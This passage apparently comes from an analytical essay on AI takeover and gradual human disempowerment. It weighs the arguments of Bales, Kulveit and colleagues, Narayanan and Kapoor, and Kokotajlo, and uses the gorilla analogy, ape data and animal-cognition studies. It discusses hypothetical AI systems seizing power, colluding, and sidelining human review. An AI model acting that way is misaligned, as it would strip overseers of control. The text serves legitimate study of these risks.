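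Slowness alone does not make people lose control, though. A company's board that meets only four times a year can still dismiss a chief executive who makes decisions every day, because the directors can understand the accounts, and courts and banks will enforce the dismissal. Aguirre's executive could lose control if the staff's reports are too complex to follow, or if the staff can ignore an order. Both are plausible with a superintelligence, but each needs an argument beyond the factor of fifty.

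The requirement that people understand the system may also be too strict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires only that the people responsible have enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop or limit the activity. An airline can ground an aircraft without knowing exactly why an engine failed. But the paper also points out that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down and still have no acceptable way to run essential services without it. For example, a hospital whose AI allocates every bed and drug could switch it off, but doing so would put patients at risk.

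Aguirre calls meaningful control of a superintelligence "essentially unattainable", but he allows that it might be technically possible if developers build formally verified systems with extreme care and expand them gradually. If so, the main obstacle is that no developer is likely to take this path while competitors are moving faster. His case therefore depends more on competition, which also drives the handover argument, than on a superintelligence's cunning.

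### Does powerful AI imply powerless people?

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales argues that the inference from AI gaining power to people losing it equivocates between two kinds of power. Power-to is the capacity to do things, while power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. When someone gains power over another person, that person is under their power by definition. But someone can gain power-to without others losing any. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while patients gain years of healthy life. AI is expected to seek power because power helps with most goals, but this reason concerns power-to, so it does not follow that people would lose anything.

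Bales then asks how people might still lose power. They might come under illegitimate control, which he calls domination. They might lose the means to build a decent life. Or humanity might lose its influence over the direction of civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement. Of his terms, disenfranchisement is closest to what most writers mean when they say that a superintelligence would dominate human decisions.

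The two obvious reasons for an AI to want power over people are to use their labour and to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that both reasons apply only within a limited range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A system below that range is too weak to control people, while one above it may have no reason to, because it has no use for human labour and human resistance can't harm it. Whether any system would fall inside the zone is an open question.

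Still, an AI can take power from people without giving them orders. If its goals call for unlimited land, energy and metals, it can leave people with too little to live on, even if they pose no threat to it. Bales accepts this and concludes that much depends on whether an AI's goals are open-ended, such as making as much money as possible for ever. He also describes a milder case in which people keep the Earth and flourish there while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would then have no say in most of what civilisation became. He leaves open whether that counts as disempowerment, and few people today would probably feel the loss.

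Bales concludes that radical disempowerment follows fairly well from the assumptions of writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but that their arguments for those assumptions are speculative. That seems a fair assessment of the takeover argument. However, he deliberately sets aside the subject of the handover argument, which is the possibility that many narrow systems could together displace people without any of them aiming to.

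### Would powerful agents cooperate instead?

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that powerful agents often coexist without one subjugating the other. Animals that could injure each other badly often make threatening displays and then withdraw instead of fighting. Bales similarly argues that countries often trade for what they might otherwise seize, because war harms even the winner. People could also ally with some AI systems against others.

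A standard model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, can be applied to a dispute between people and an AI over resources worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side loses 10. If the AI would win with probability p, then fighting is worth 100p − 10 to the AI and 100(1 − p) − 10 to people. These values always add up to 80, while a peaceful division shares out 100, so some division is better for both sides than a war.

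When p is 0.5, each side will accept anything above 40, and the split will be roughly even. When p is 0.95, the AI will accept nothing below 85, and people do better by accepting almost any share than by fighting. The two sides still avoid war, but the AI gets nearly everything, because the terms of the peace depend on what would happen in a fight. Cooperation is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would attack people, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would get its way.

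The model also assumes that both sides know p and will keep their word. A group that grows weaker every year has reason to doubt that a stronger partner will continue to honour their bargain. The essay's examples concern "mutually-powerful" agents, so the comparison applies only if people remain powerful enough.

### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

Any takeover plan has to work in a world that even a superintelligence could not fully predict. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, uses the game to explain chaos, the tendency of small errors in some systems to grow exponentially. Suppose each bounce multiplies the error in a forecast of the ball's position by five. An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to more than two centimetres, about the size of the ball, after twelve bounces. Measuring the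 starting position a thousand times more precisely, if that were possible, would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. Greater intelligence does not help, because the error comes from the measurement.

Missing data is another limit. Reasoning alone can't show whether a new drug causes liver damage after six months if no one has taken it for that long and existing knowledge of biology doesn't settle the question. A superintelligence could design a better trial but would still have to wait for at least some of the results. A plan to seize power would probably depend on many such facts, such as how a particular general would react to an order that looked odd.

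However, good pinball players can control the ball without predicting its path twelve bounces ahead. They catch it on a flipper, aim again and keep it away from the parts of the table where they lose control. Similarly, an agent that observes often and corrects quickly needs only short forecasts. People face the same chaos and correct more slowly, so it does not protect them from a more capable AI. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), accepted that prediction has limits but concluded from research on human expertise that AI could still improve substantially on human thinking.

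The limits on prediction matter most for a plan that has to work the first time. An AI that people would shut down after a failed attempt has to allow for what it cannot foresee, which gives it a reason to wait unless it has little to lose by failing. The limits matter much less when people hand over decisions gradually, because each step is small and a firm can undo one that goes wrong.

### Handing decisions over because rivals do

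The handover argument does not need an AI with goals of its own. Its premises are mostly about people:

1. AI will make many important decisions better, faster or more cheaply than people.
2. Organisations that let AI make these decisions will do better than organisations that don't.
3. Organisations that fall behind will shrink, fail or copy their rivals.
4. No rule that binds all the competitors will stop this.
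5. Once people have stopped making the decisions, they will find it hard to take them back.

Growiec and Prettner argue that a company may want to keep some discretion, but "cut-throat competitive pressures" can force it to give this up. Across a whole economy, they think human decisions, being orders of magnitude slower, would hold back growth so much that somebody would eventually remove them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Cotra calls the end point an "obsolescence regime", in which companies can't compete and countries can't win wars unless they let AI make their decisions.

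*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as the ability to set goals and achieve them, and finds that people can lose some of it to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

### When does human review cost too much?

Suppose an AI at a lending firm decides on one loan application a minute, and a human reviewer needs an hour to check a decision properly. The reviewer can check at most one decision in sixty. To check them all, the firm would need sixty reviewers at work at any moment. The AI runs for 168 hours a week and a person works about 40, so the firm would have to employ about 250 people, at a cost of about $600,000 a week if each earned $60 an hour. If the firm kept one reviewer and refused to lend without approval, a rival that lent without human review could process at least sixty applications for each one the firm processed.

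Whether a review is worth its price depends on what it prevents. Let p be the share of the AI's decisions that are bad, q the share of bad decisions that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from a bad decision. Checking one decision saves pqL on average. The firm gains only if this exceeds the reviewer's pay plus the cost of delay and of good loans that the reviewer wrongly blocks. Ignoring the last two, and assuming that the reviewer catches 80% of bad decisions, gives these results:

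| Case | Bad decisions among those checked | Loss from each | Saved per review | Does a $60 review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 1 in 200 | $5,000 | $20 | No |
| Large loans | 1 in 200 | $50,000 | $200 | Yes |
| Large loans, better AI | 1 in 2,000 | $50,000 | $20 | No |
| Small loans, only the riskiest checked | 15 in 100 | $5,000 | $600 | Yes |

When the AI improves, reviewing the large loans is no longer worth the cost, even though the reviewer is as good as before. The case for review weakens further if the AI becomes better at lending than the reviewer, because the reviewer will then miss more of the bad loans and block more of the good ones. Experiments can measure how well people and AI systems actually perform together.

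The last row gives a reason for optimism. Suppose 30 of 6,000 decisions are bad, and software flags the 100 riskiest, which include 15 of the bad ones. One reviewer can check all 100 and will catch 12 of the 15. Checking 100 decisions at random would catch fewer than one on average. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends arrangements of this kind, with limited permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses instead of manual approval of every decision. But the reviewer then depends on the flagging software, which may well be another AI.

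A firm that asks a reviewer to approve sixty decisions an hour can end up with human review in name only. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without real engagement. It also warns against placing people in the process merely to absorb liability, a role known as a "moral crumple zone".

Law could preserve real review even where review lowers profits. Suppose that a bad small loan costs the firm $5,000 and the borrower another $50,000. A review then saves $220 in total but only $20 for the firm, so the firm will drop it. If the law made the firm compensate borrowers, the review would save the firm the full $220, and the firm would keep it. But liability works only when someone can notice the bad decision and trace it to the firm. It also gives the firm no reason to keep a reviewer once the AI is much better.

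Requiring human review directly would go further. If every lender has to spend an hour of human time on each loan above a certain size, no lender gains an advantage by skipping it. The European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, gave people a qualified right to refuse decisions that seriously affect them and that a machine makes alone. A rule like this has to specify what counts as review, or firms will just have someone sign off on the machine's decisions. It also has to cover the relevant competitors, which is feasible for mortgages because the borrowers and the houses are in one country. Armies compete across borders and have no common legislature, so premise 4 is much more plausible for them.

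### Gradual disempowerment

Competition explains why a firm would delegate decisions to machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to explain why people as a whole could not take those decisions back. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. That need has protected human interests even where nobody intended it to, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human labour.

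In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. People can spend mainly because they are paid to work. If AI did the work, that pay would by default go elsewhere, and producers would have less reason to make what people want. Firms and workers might also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make the replacement more necessary when it came.

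States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that orders its troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and automated forces would remove that worry. Kulveit and colleagues compare states that automate these roles to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

The comparison supports the argument only in part. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found any. Pensioners in most rich countries do little paid work but have plenty of political influence. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and its army, and pensioners live in states that depend on other people's work. No government has yet been able to function with almost none of its citizens' work, so neither oil states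 nor pensioners can show what would happen if one could.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would live on government payments, so the government would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes. Similarly, a state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain control over what they read. They conclude that people can't rely on the economy, culture and the state to correct each other, because the same incentives affect all three.

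Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In the relative form, people are richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of what happens. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. The relative form follows fairly directly if AI does nearly all the work and makes most of the investment decisions. The absolute form also requires people to lose their property and votes, or for both to stop protecting them. That is a much longer chain of events, so people would have more chances to notice and object.

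### Could institutions keep control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject the view behind both arguments. They distinguish capability from power. An AI might be extremely good at many tasks, they argue, but it gains power over the world only when people connect it to something and give it permission to act. They expect people to do this slowly, just as factories were slow to adopt electricity. In the meantime, institutions can control AI with familiar methods such as audits, circuit breakers and strict limits on what each system may access. They expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work.

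Narayanan and Kapoor also think that competition often rewards companies for keeping AI under control, because customers and regulators punish companies whose badly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. For example, Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian, while its more cautious rival Waymo kept expanding. If this is typical, premise 2 of the handover argument is wrong for as long as AI makes serious mistakes that people can see.

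The example works because everyone can recognise a car accident. Nothing as recognisable happens when a ministry loses the last official who understands its pension rules, or when a board approves its fortieth AI-written strategy in a row. The market penalty for failure also doesn't apply to a firm that succeeds without people. As AI becomes more reliable, quality becomes a weaker reason to keep people in control, as it did for the large loans above.

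Their case is also more about whether a general superintelligence will exist than about what it would do. In 2025 they doubted that AI would greatly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and those abilities would matter a lot in any contest for control. If they are right, there is little reason to fear a takeover, but assuming a general superintelligence means assuming they are wrong on this point. Audits and access limits might still contain such a system, but they would have to withstand an intelligent opponent as well as ordinary errors.

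Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan developed the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but still expect changes in people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also add a call to reform institutions. They accept that existing institutions might not keep control by default, which puts them closer to Kulveit and colleagues than the title of the 2025 essay suggests. The remaining disagreement is largely about time. Legislators can respond to what they see if organisations take decades to hand over their decisions, but the rules will probably come too late if competition forces the change within a few years.

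### Would an aligned superintelligence decide too?

People might lose control of decisions even if developers built an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals match people's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that solving alignment gets humanity only through Phase 1. In "Phase 2", people have to keep control of a world in which AI is better than they are at essentially everything, or else plan for losing control. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that even a perfectly aligned AI would leave people with an unpleasant choice between letting it decide and accepting worse results to keep their freedom.

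In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to seize control if the systems chose to. They hand over decisions when the systems make the choices in practice, even if a person still approves them. Kokotajlo's example is a child king who trusts his grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

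In AI 2027, an aligned superintelligence negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the human committee in charge raises no objection. Whenever members had objected before, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree. Nobody deceives or threatens them, and they keep a veto, but they never have a good reason to use it. If this counts as domination, an aligned superintelligence would very probably dominate decisions, perhaps more completely than a hostile one, since nobody would be trying to stop it.

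A commenter on the essay objected that "trust handoff" is too vague a concept, because a company's employees could also wreck it if they all decided to, yet nobody says that the shareholders have handed over control. The comparison is a good one, but employees have different interests and would find it hard to conspire, which might not be true of thousands of copies of one AI. Growiec and Prettner expect decisions to become centralised because software can copy itself perfectly onto all the available hardware, and they think one system might eventually dominate the others. A society that relied on several independently built systems would be more like the company, provided that the systems did not collude.

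Whether this would be a loss depends partly on what people value about deciding. Someone who cares only about results should welcome a better decision-maker. Bales describes a basketball coach who has a great deal of power over the players, with their consent and for their benefit, without disempowering them. He also discusses, without endorsing it, a rival view that people are unfree whenever someone could control them illegitimately, even if that never happens. This objection would apply even to an aligned superintelligence, just as it applies to a kind master.

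People who value making their own choices could also want the AI to respect that, and a truly aligned system would take this into account. It might let them decide how to raise their children or what their town should look like, while managing epidemics itself. Competition makes this harder, because a country whose AI waited for citizens to deliberate could fall behind one whose AI did not. Such restraint would be safest if only one such system existed, or if rival systems could agree on it.

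Alignment also leaves room for disagreement about values. Kokotajlo compares handing decisions to an AI to a charity's board hiring a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and always obey orders, yet have a different attitude to risk and lead the charity in a direction the board never wanted. He expects the people who run AI programmes to trust AI while it is still dangerous, and later to keep requiring human approval after it has become only a hindrance.

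*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people should not dismantle their own institutions after handing decisions to AI systems, because it is likely enough that the systems would hand the decisions back. Keeping those institutions would be expensive. A country that wanted to run its own tax system again after twenty years would need officials who still knew how, so it would have to train and pay them throughout that time even though an AI was doing the work better.

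## What human power over other animals shows

The arguments for takeover and handover are about machines that do not exist yet. Russell and Bostrom both use an existing case, human power over other animals, to suggest how a more intelligent machine might gain power over people.

### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell wrote that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". In the same passage, which the AI safety researcher Scott Emmons quotes, Russell defines the gorilla problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. Bostrom had already made the comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that people are weaker than many animals but have cleverer brains,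 so the gorillas' fate now depends more on people than on gorillas.

Written out, the inference is:

1. Humans differ from other apes mainly in intelligence, and this difference gave them their power.
2. Human actions now determine what happens to the other apes.
3. A general superintelligence would exceed people in intelligence, as people exceed apes.
4. Its actions would therefore determine what happened to people.

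This is an argument from analogy, so its premises could all be true and its conclusion still false. Its strength depends mostly on why humans became powerful and whether the same cause would apply to machines.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. This is more demanding than what Bales calls power-to, because it requires succeeding even when others resist. People have this kind of power over gorillas. A mining company that wants a forest does not need the gorillas' agreement and has little to fear from their resistance.

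### How far apes depend on people

There are more than 300,000 gorillas, but nearly all are of one subspecies. The table combines figures from Mongabay's *As human Ebola cases climb in DRC* (2026), Solarz's *A New IUCN Green Status Assessment on the Eastern Gorilla* (2026), and *Apes Overview*, which gives the 2013 count.

| Gorilla subspecies | Latest estimate | Date | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
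| Western lowland | About 316,000 | 2018 | Nearly 362,000 in 2013 |
| Grauer's | Fewer than 3,800 | 2016 | 16,900 two decades before |
| Mountain | Just over 1,000 | 2018 | 620 at an earlier count |
| Cross River | Under 300 | Undated | None reliable |

Some of these numbers are old because war has kept researchers out of the forests. Other apes are also endangered. Only about 767 Tapanuli orangutans remain, according to *Most endangered primate species identified in new report*.

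Hunting is the most widespread threat at the 70 gorilla sites in Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *The APES Atlas*, followed by logging, agriculture and mining. These threats make each other worse. CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2025), a report for the treaty that regulates trade in wildlife, describes how energy and mining projects open new roads, which bring in workers, settlements, disease and a commercial trade in wild meat. According to Lab Manager's *Great Ape Assessment Reveals Human Activity Is Greatest Driver of Ape Abundance*, the first Africa-wide assessment of great apes found that roads, human population density and GDP mattered more to ape numbers than ecological factors such as forest cover.

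Most of this harm is a side effect. Loggers want timber and miners want metal. Hunters kill gorillas deliberately, but they want meat or money, and they would get neither if the gorillas disappeared. Grauer's gorillas declined by 77% even though governments have given all seven species of great ape the treaty's strictest protection. Humans therefore have power over gorillas without any person or government controlling what happens to them. If the analogy holds, people could come to depend on AI systems without any person or AI system having chosen that result.

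Mountain gorillas are better evidence of dependence on humans than the declining subspecies. Their numbers rose because people patrolled the parks, monitored the animals daily and sent vets to treat them, not because the gorillas had become cleverer. Such support can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the gorillas. A vet told Mongabay that many conservation groups had to reduce their staff and programmes when the United States cut its foreign aid.

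People do not control everything, though. An Ebola outbreak in 2002 and 2003 killed about 5,000 western lowland gorillas around a sanctuary in the Republic of Congo. Of the 143 gorillas that researchers there knew individually, 130 disappeared within four months.

The same dependence extends far beyond apes. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts humans at 36% of the total weight of all mammals, livestock and pets at 59%, and wild mammals, from mice to whales, at 5%. The wild figure is uncertain because researchers have population counts for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and estimate the rest with a statistical model. Any plausible error would still leave it far below 10%.

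In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Since then the wild total has more than halved, while the combined weight of people and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. Some of the decline came from deliberate killing rather than side effects of other human activity. Whalers hunted whales, and the total weight of marine mammals fell by about 70%.

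Cattle account for 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than people do. By weight they are the most successful mammals on Earth, but people decide how they live and when they die. Dogs, whales and mountain gorillas have fared differently, largely because people wanted different things from them. The comparison with animals is therefore evidence about who would determine the outcome, but it gives little idea of whether that outcome would be good, because that would depend on what the superintelligence wanted.

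### Was it intelligence or accumulated knowledge?

The claim that humans owe their power to intelligence is weaker than it looks. Russell accepts in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. He mentions this to show that an animal can beat people on one dimension of intelligence and still survive only because people allow it. But if a single chimpanzee is nearly as intelligent as a single person, something other than individual intelligence may explain the difference in power.

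*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two explanations of human ability. The first is that humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, in which case young children should outperform other apes on every kind of task. The second is that humans are specially adapted to learn from each other. In that case, children should at first be ahead only on social tasks and acquire their other advantages later from the people around them.

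The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre and were used to people. Each participant worked alone with an experimenter for three to five hours in total, spread over several days. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a hidden reward when the experimenter moved it. The social tasks involved learning from others, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. These are the average scores on each group of tasks and on four of the individual ones:

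| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. The biggest difference was in learning from a demonstration, the skill a species most needs to pass on what it knows.

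Children and chimpanzees had equal averages on the physical tasks, but their scores differed on some of them. Children did better on all three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, and chimpanzees caught up only because they were much better with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human ability may be a broader one, understanding hidden causes, of which other minds are one example. People also designed and ran the tests, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage, but the researchers found no sign of this on the social tasks.

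A more serious problem with using the experiment to assess the gorilla argument is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers whose brains and reasoning still had many years to develop. The experiment shows that humans are unusually good at social learning very early in life, but no ethical experiment could show that adults who had never been taught anything would be no better than chimpanzees at physical problems.

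The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues more broadly in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that human power comes from culture, according to a commenter on the forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. Skills improve over many lifetimes because each generation copies the last and adds a little. European explorers sometimes died in places where local hunter-gatherers lived well, because intelligence could not replace local knowledge of how to find and prepare food. Some small, isolated societies even lost the ability to make boats and other complex tools. Culture also changed the human body. Cooking made food easier to digest, so humans could evolve smaller guts and larger brains, which let them learn still more from each other.

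A simple model shows why reliable copying matters so much. Suppose each generation retains a share r of what the previous one knew and adds one discovery. Knowledge then levels off at 1/(1 − r) discoveries. A species that passes on half of what it knows will never have more than 2, while one that passes on 99% will approach 100, even though its members are no more inventive.

History strongly supports the cultural explanation. David Chapman, another writer quoted in the discussion, argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly did not happen because people were born smarter. The growth in human and livestock biomass since the 1850s is also far too recent for changes in the brain to explain it. But Chapman probably underrates early humans. The biomass of wild land mammals had already fallen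 from about 120 million tonnes to 90 million by 10,000 years ago, when farming had barely begun, and human hunters are among the likely causes.

The two explanations can also be combined. Accumulating knowledge takes a brain that can learn language and imitate well, which is why chimpanzees raised among people do not build up knowledge as humans do. Bostrom combines the explanations, arguing that relatively minor changes in the brain allowed humans to think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and build up information over generations. That seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, and it implies that a small difference in ability can lead to an enormous difference in power, but only after a long time and through the work of many individuals.

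### What each explanation implies for AI

If humans became powerful because of their individual intelligence, the main thing to watch is how well a single AI system can think. One very intelligent system might alone gain as much power over people as people have over gorillas.

If accumulated knowledge explains human power over other animals, a brilliant machine working alone would be less of a threat, much as a physicist alone on an island would struggle to make bronze. Critics of the gorilla argument often end with this point, but AI systems start with a large share of human culture, because developers train them on what people have written, and they could add to it in ways people cannot. A human expert takes 20 to 30 years to raise and train, and the expertise is lost when the person dies, while software can copy itself in minutes. Russell expects every machine that runs general-purpose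 AI, from surgical robots to drones, to have access to all of humanity's knowledge and skills. If one of them learned a better way to repair a bridge, the others could have the skill the same day.

The essay responds that passing on knowledge at all, as humans do and chimpanzees barely do, may matter far more than doing it better. The model above partly supports this response. People with libraries already retain nearly everything they write down, so perfect copying would help AI less than it would have helped prehistoric humans. Most of the advantage would have to come from speed. If AI systems could pass on all their knowledge daily, they would do so about 9,000 times in a 25-year human generation. But they would not make 9,000 times as many discoveries, because many require experiments that take months.

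People could also use an AI's discoveries, which gorillas cannot do with human science. An AI that discovered a new drug could publish the recipe. But this would help people keep up only if the AI had reason to share its knowledge and expressed it in a form they could understand. Skills that a neural network stores as billions of numbers can pass easily from one copy of the network to another, but people cannot read them.

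The cultural explanation also makes machines seem more likely to gain control through a gradual handover of institutions than through one clever machine outwitting people. Human power depends on farms, factories, laboratories and governments, which people currently run, and a machine would need these or replacements for them. The same explanation suggests the precaution of limiting what AI systems can pass to each other without human inspection, although developers would then give up some of the benefits of AI.

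### Is one case enough?

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the gorilla argument relies on a single example. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but they do not control what happens to leopards, which sometimes kill them. The author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls the others. Ravens do not control other animals either, though *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that they perform about as well as great apes on similar tests.

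Humans prevailed over thousands of species for the same reasons, so it is more accurate to count this as one success than as thousands. A crude rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the counting matters. After s successes in n trials, it estimates the probability of another success as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Counting 1,000 species as 1,000 successes gives 99.9%, while counting them as one success gives 67%. Adding chimpanzees and leopards as a failure lowers the second estimate to 50%. None of these numbers is a serious forecast for AI, but the confidence that many people draw from human power over animals seems to come from counting one event many times.

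The usual reply is that intelligence brings dominance only above a threshold. Below it, being cleverer helps an animal find food and avoid some predators, but strength and speed matter as much. A species above the threshold can accumulate knowledge and make weapons, and its rivals cannot adapt quickly enough. This explanation fits both humans and chimpanzees, but it was devised to fit them. It also weakens the original inference, because people are already above the threshold. A superintelligence might have to cross a second threshold to dominate people as people dominate gorillas, and nobody knows whether one exists.

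However, a second threshold may not be necessary. Some human societies conquered others whose people had the same kind of brain, so large differences in knowledge and organisation can be enough for one group to dominate another. Those conquests seem closer to the case of AI than our power over gorillas does, because both sides could accumulate knowledge and one was further ahead.

### Animals that thrive beside people

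Rats, cockroaches and mosquitoes do well in a world that people dominate, despite long and expensive efforts to get rid of them. Vinge accepted a similar point about bacteria. If creatures much less intelligent than people can resist human control, people might be able to resist control by a superintelligence.

These animals survive because they are small, breed fast and can live on very little, so killing the last of them is usually not worth the effort. People can sometimes manage it when they care enough. They cleared the rats from South Georgia, an island of about 3,500 square kilometres, by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters. Humans are large and slow to reproduce, like gorillas, but they are also numerous, widespread and adaptable, like rats. The comparison gives some reason to expect that people would be hard to wipe out, but no reason to expect that they would keep control, since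 rats have no influence over where people build cities or what they throw away.

The weaker side in a conflict can sometimes win by committing itself in advance. A commenter on the essay gives the example of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will beat a cleverer one who wants to live. People might protect themselves in the same way, by committing to shut down the power grid if an AI broke certain rules. But this works only while they can still cause a loss that the AI cares about and cannot avoid, and gorillas cannot make a threat of this kind against humans.

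### Gorillas did not design humans

The gorillas' ancestors never decided to produce a smarter species and had no influence on what it would want. People would build a superintelligence on purpose, as Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* notes, and Bostrom says their one advantage is that "we get to make the first move". This is probably the most important difference between the two cases. If gorillas had been able to make humans care about gorillas above all else, humans probably wouldn't have cleared their forests.

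Breeding shows that one species can shape another's mind to suit its purposes. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, and Herrmann and colleagues link this to dogs' selection for life among people. But the breeders were more intelligent than the dogs and had thousands of years to correct their mistakes. A bad-tempered dog could bite someone, but it could not hide its temper until it was stronger than its owner.

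Russell doubts that developers can protect people through a machine's design with current methods, because they have to give the machine its objectives and cannot state human preferences completely and correctly. If he is right, people could end up like the gorillas through their own mistake. But people, unlike the gorillas, also have the choice not to build a superintelligence until they know how to give it the right goals, if they can get every capable developer to wait.

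## What animals understand of human institutions

A mining licence can decide whether a gorilla's forest survives, but no gorilla knows that licences exist. The gorilla problem is about power, but the gap between people and animals also supports an argument about prediction. A fox can live its whole life in London with no idea of money, law or government. It may learn which mornings the rubbish bags appear, but it can't know that a council chose those mornings. If a superintelligence were as far above people as people are above foxes, people might live among its works without understanding what most of them were for. Like the fox, which has no reason to suspect that a council exists, they might not even notice that they were missing anything.

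### Vinge's goldfish and Finney's insects

Vinge preferred to use a goldfish as his example. In an interview quoted in Futurismic's *Singularity school with Vernor Vinge* (2009), he says that before Gutenberg, anyone could have explained what a printing press was and what it would lead to, and the listener would have understood, though they might not have believed it. Nobody could explain a printing press to a goldfish, and Vinge thinks it would be similarly hopeless to explain the world after the singularity to people today. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) includes a 2008 interview in which Vinge also says that a goldfish could not understand the conversation the two of them were having.

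The comparison is powerful because the goldfish's problem isn't a lack of information, so a library would not help it. But the printing press can also support the opposite conclusion. A medieval listener could understand a machine that nobody had built yet, because people can form ideas of things they have never seen. Perhaps they could do the same with the works of a superintelligence. Vinge needs a further reason to think that people would be like the goldfish rather than the medieval listener.

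In a 1998 post to the Extropians email list, the programmer Hal Finney questioned the common claim that trying to understand minds beyond the human level is as hopeless as an insect trying to understand human society. He replied that insects probably don't understand anything, so the comparison only works if "understanding" is replaced with something insects can do. Insects do have a model of the world, even if it is only built into their instincts. A butterfly finds flowers and avoids large animals, including people. Some of those people would have tried to catch it, so its model predicted the danger correctly. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people for a very long time without predicting "the full richness of human behavior". Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about far greater minds, at a level that people can understand.

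Finney was right that prediction doesn't require full understanding, but his test is easy to pass. He asks how well an insect predicts the things its own model covers. A butterfly that dodges a net passes, even though it cannot foresee that a farmer will plough up its meadow in the spring, which matters far more to it. His examples are also species whose instincts happened to suit life with people. Natural selection produced those instincts over many generations by killing insects that predicted badly, and people would not want to learn about a superintelligence through repeated fatal mistakes. Monkeys, elephants and crows are a better test because they can learn about people within one lifetime.

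### Monkeys that spend tokens

In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) introduced money to a colony of capuchins, small South American monkeys. Six adults learned to exchange aluminium discs for food. In each trial, a monkey entered a testing chamber alone, where two experimenters on opposite sides offered different foods, and gave a disc to the experimenter whose offer it preferred.

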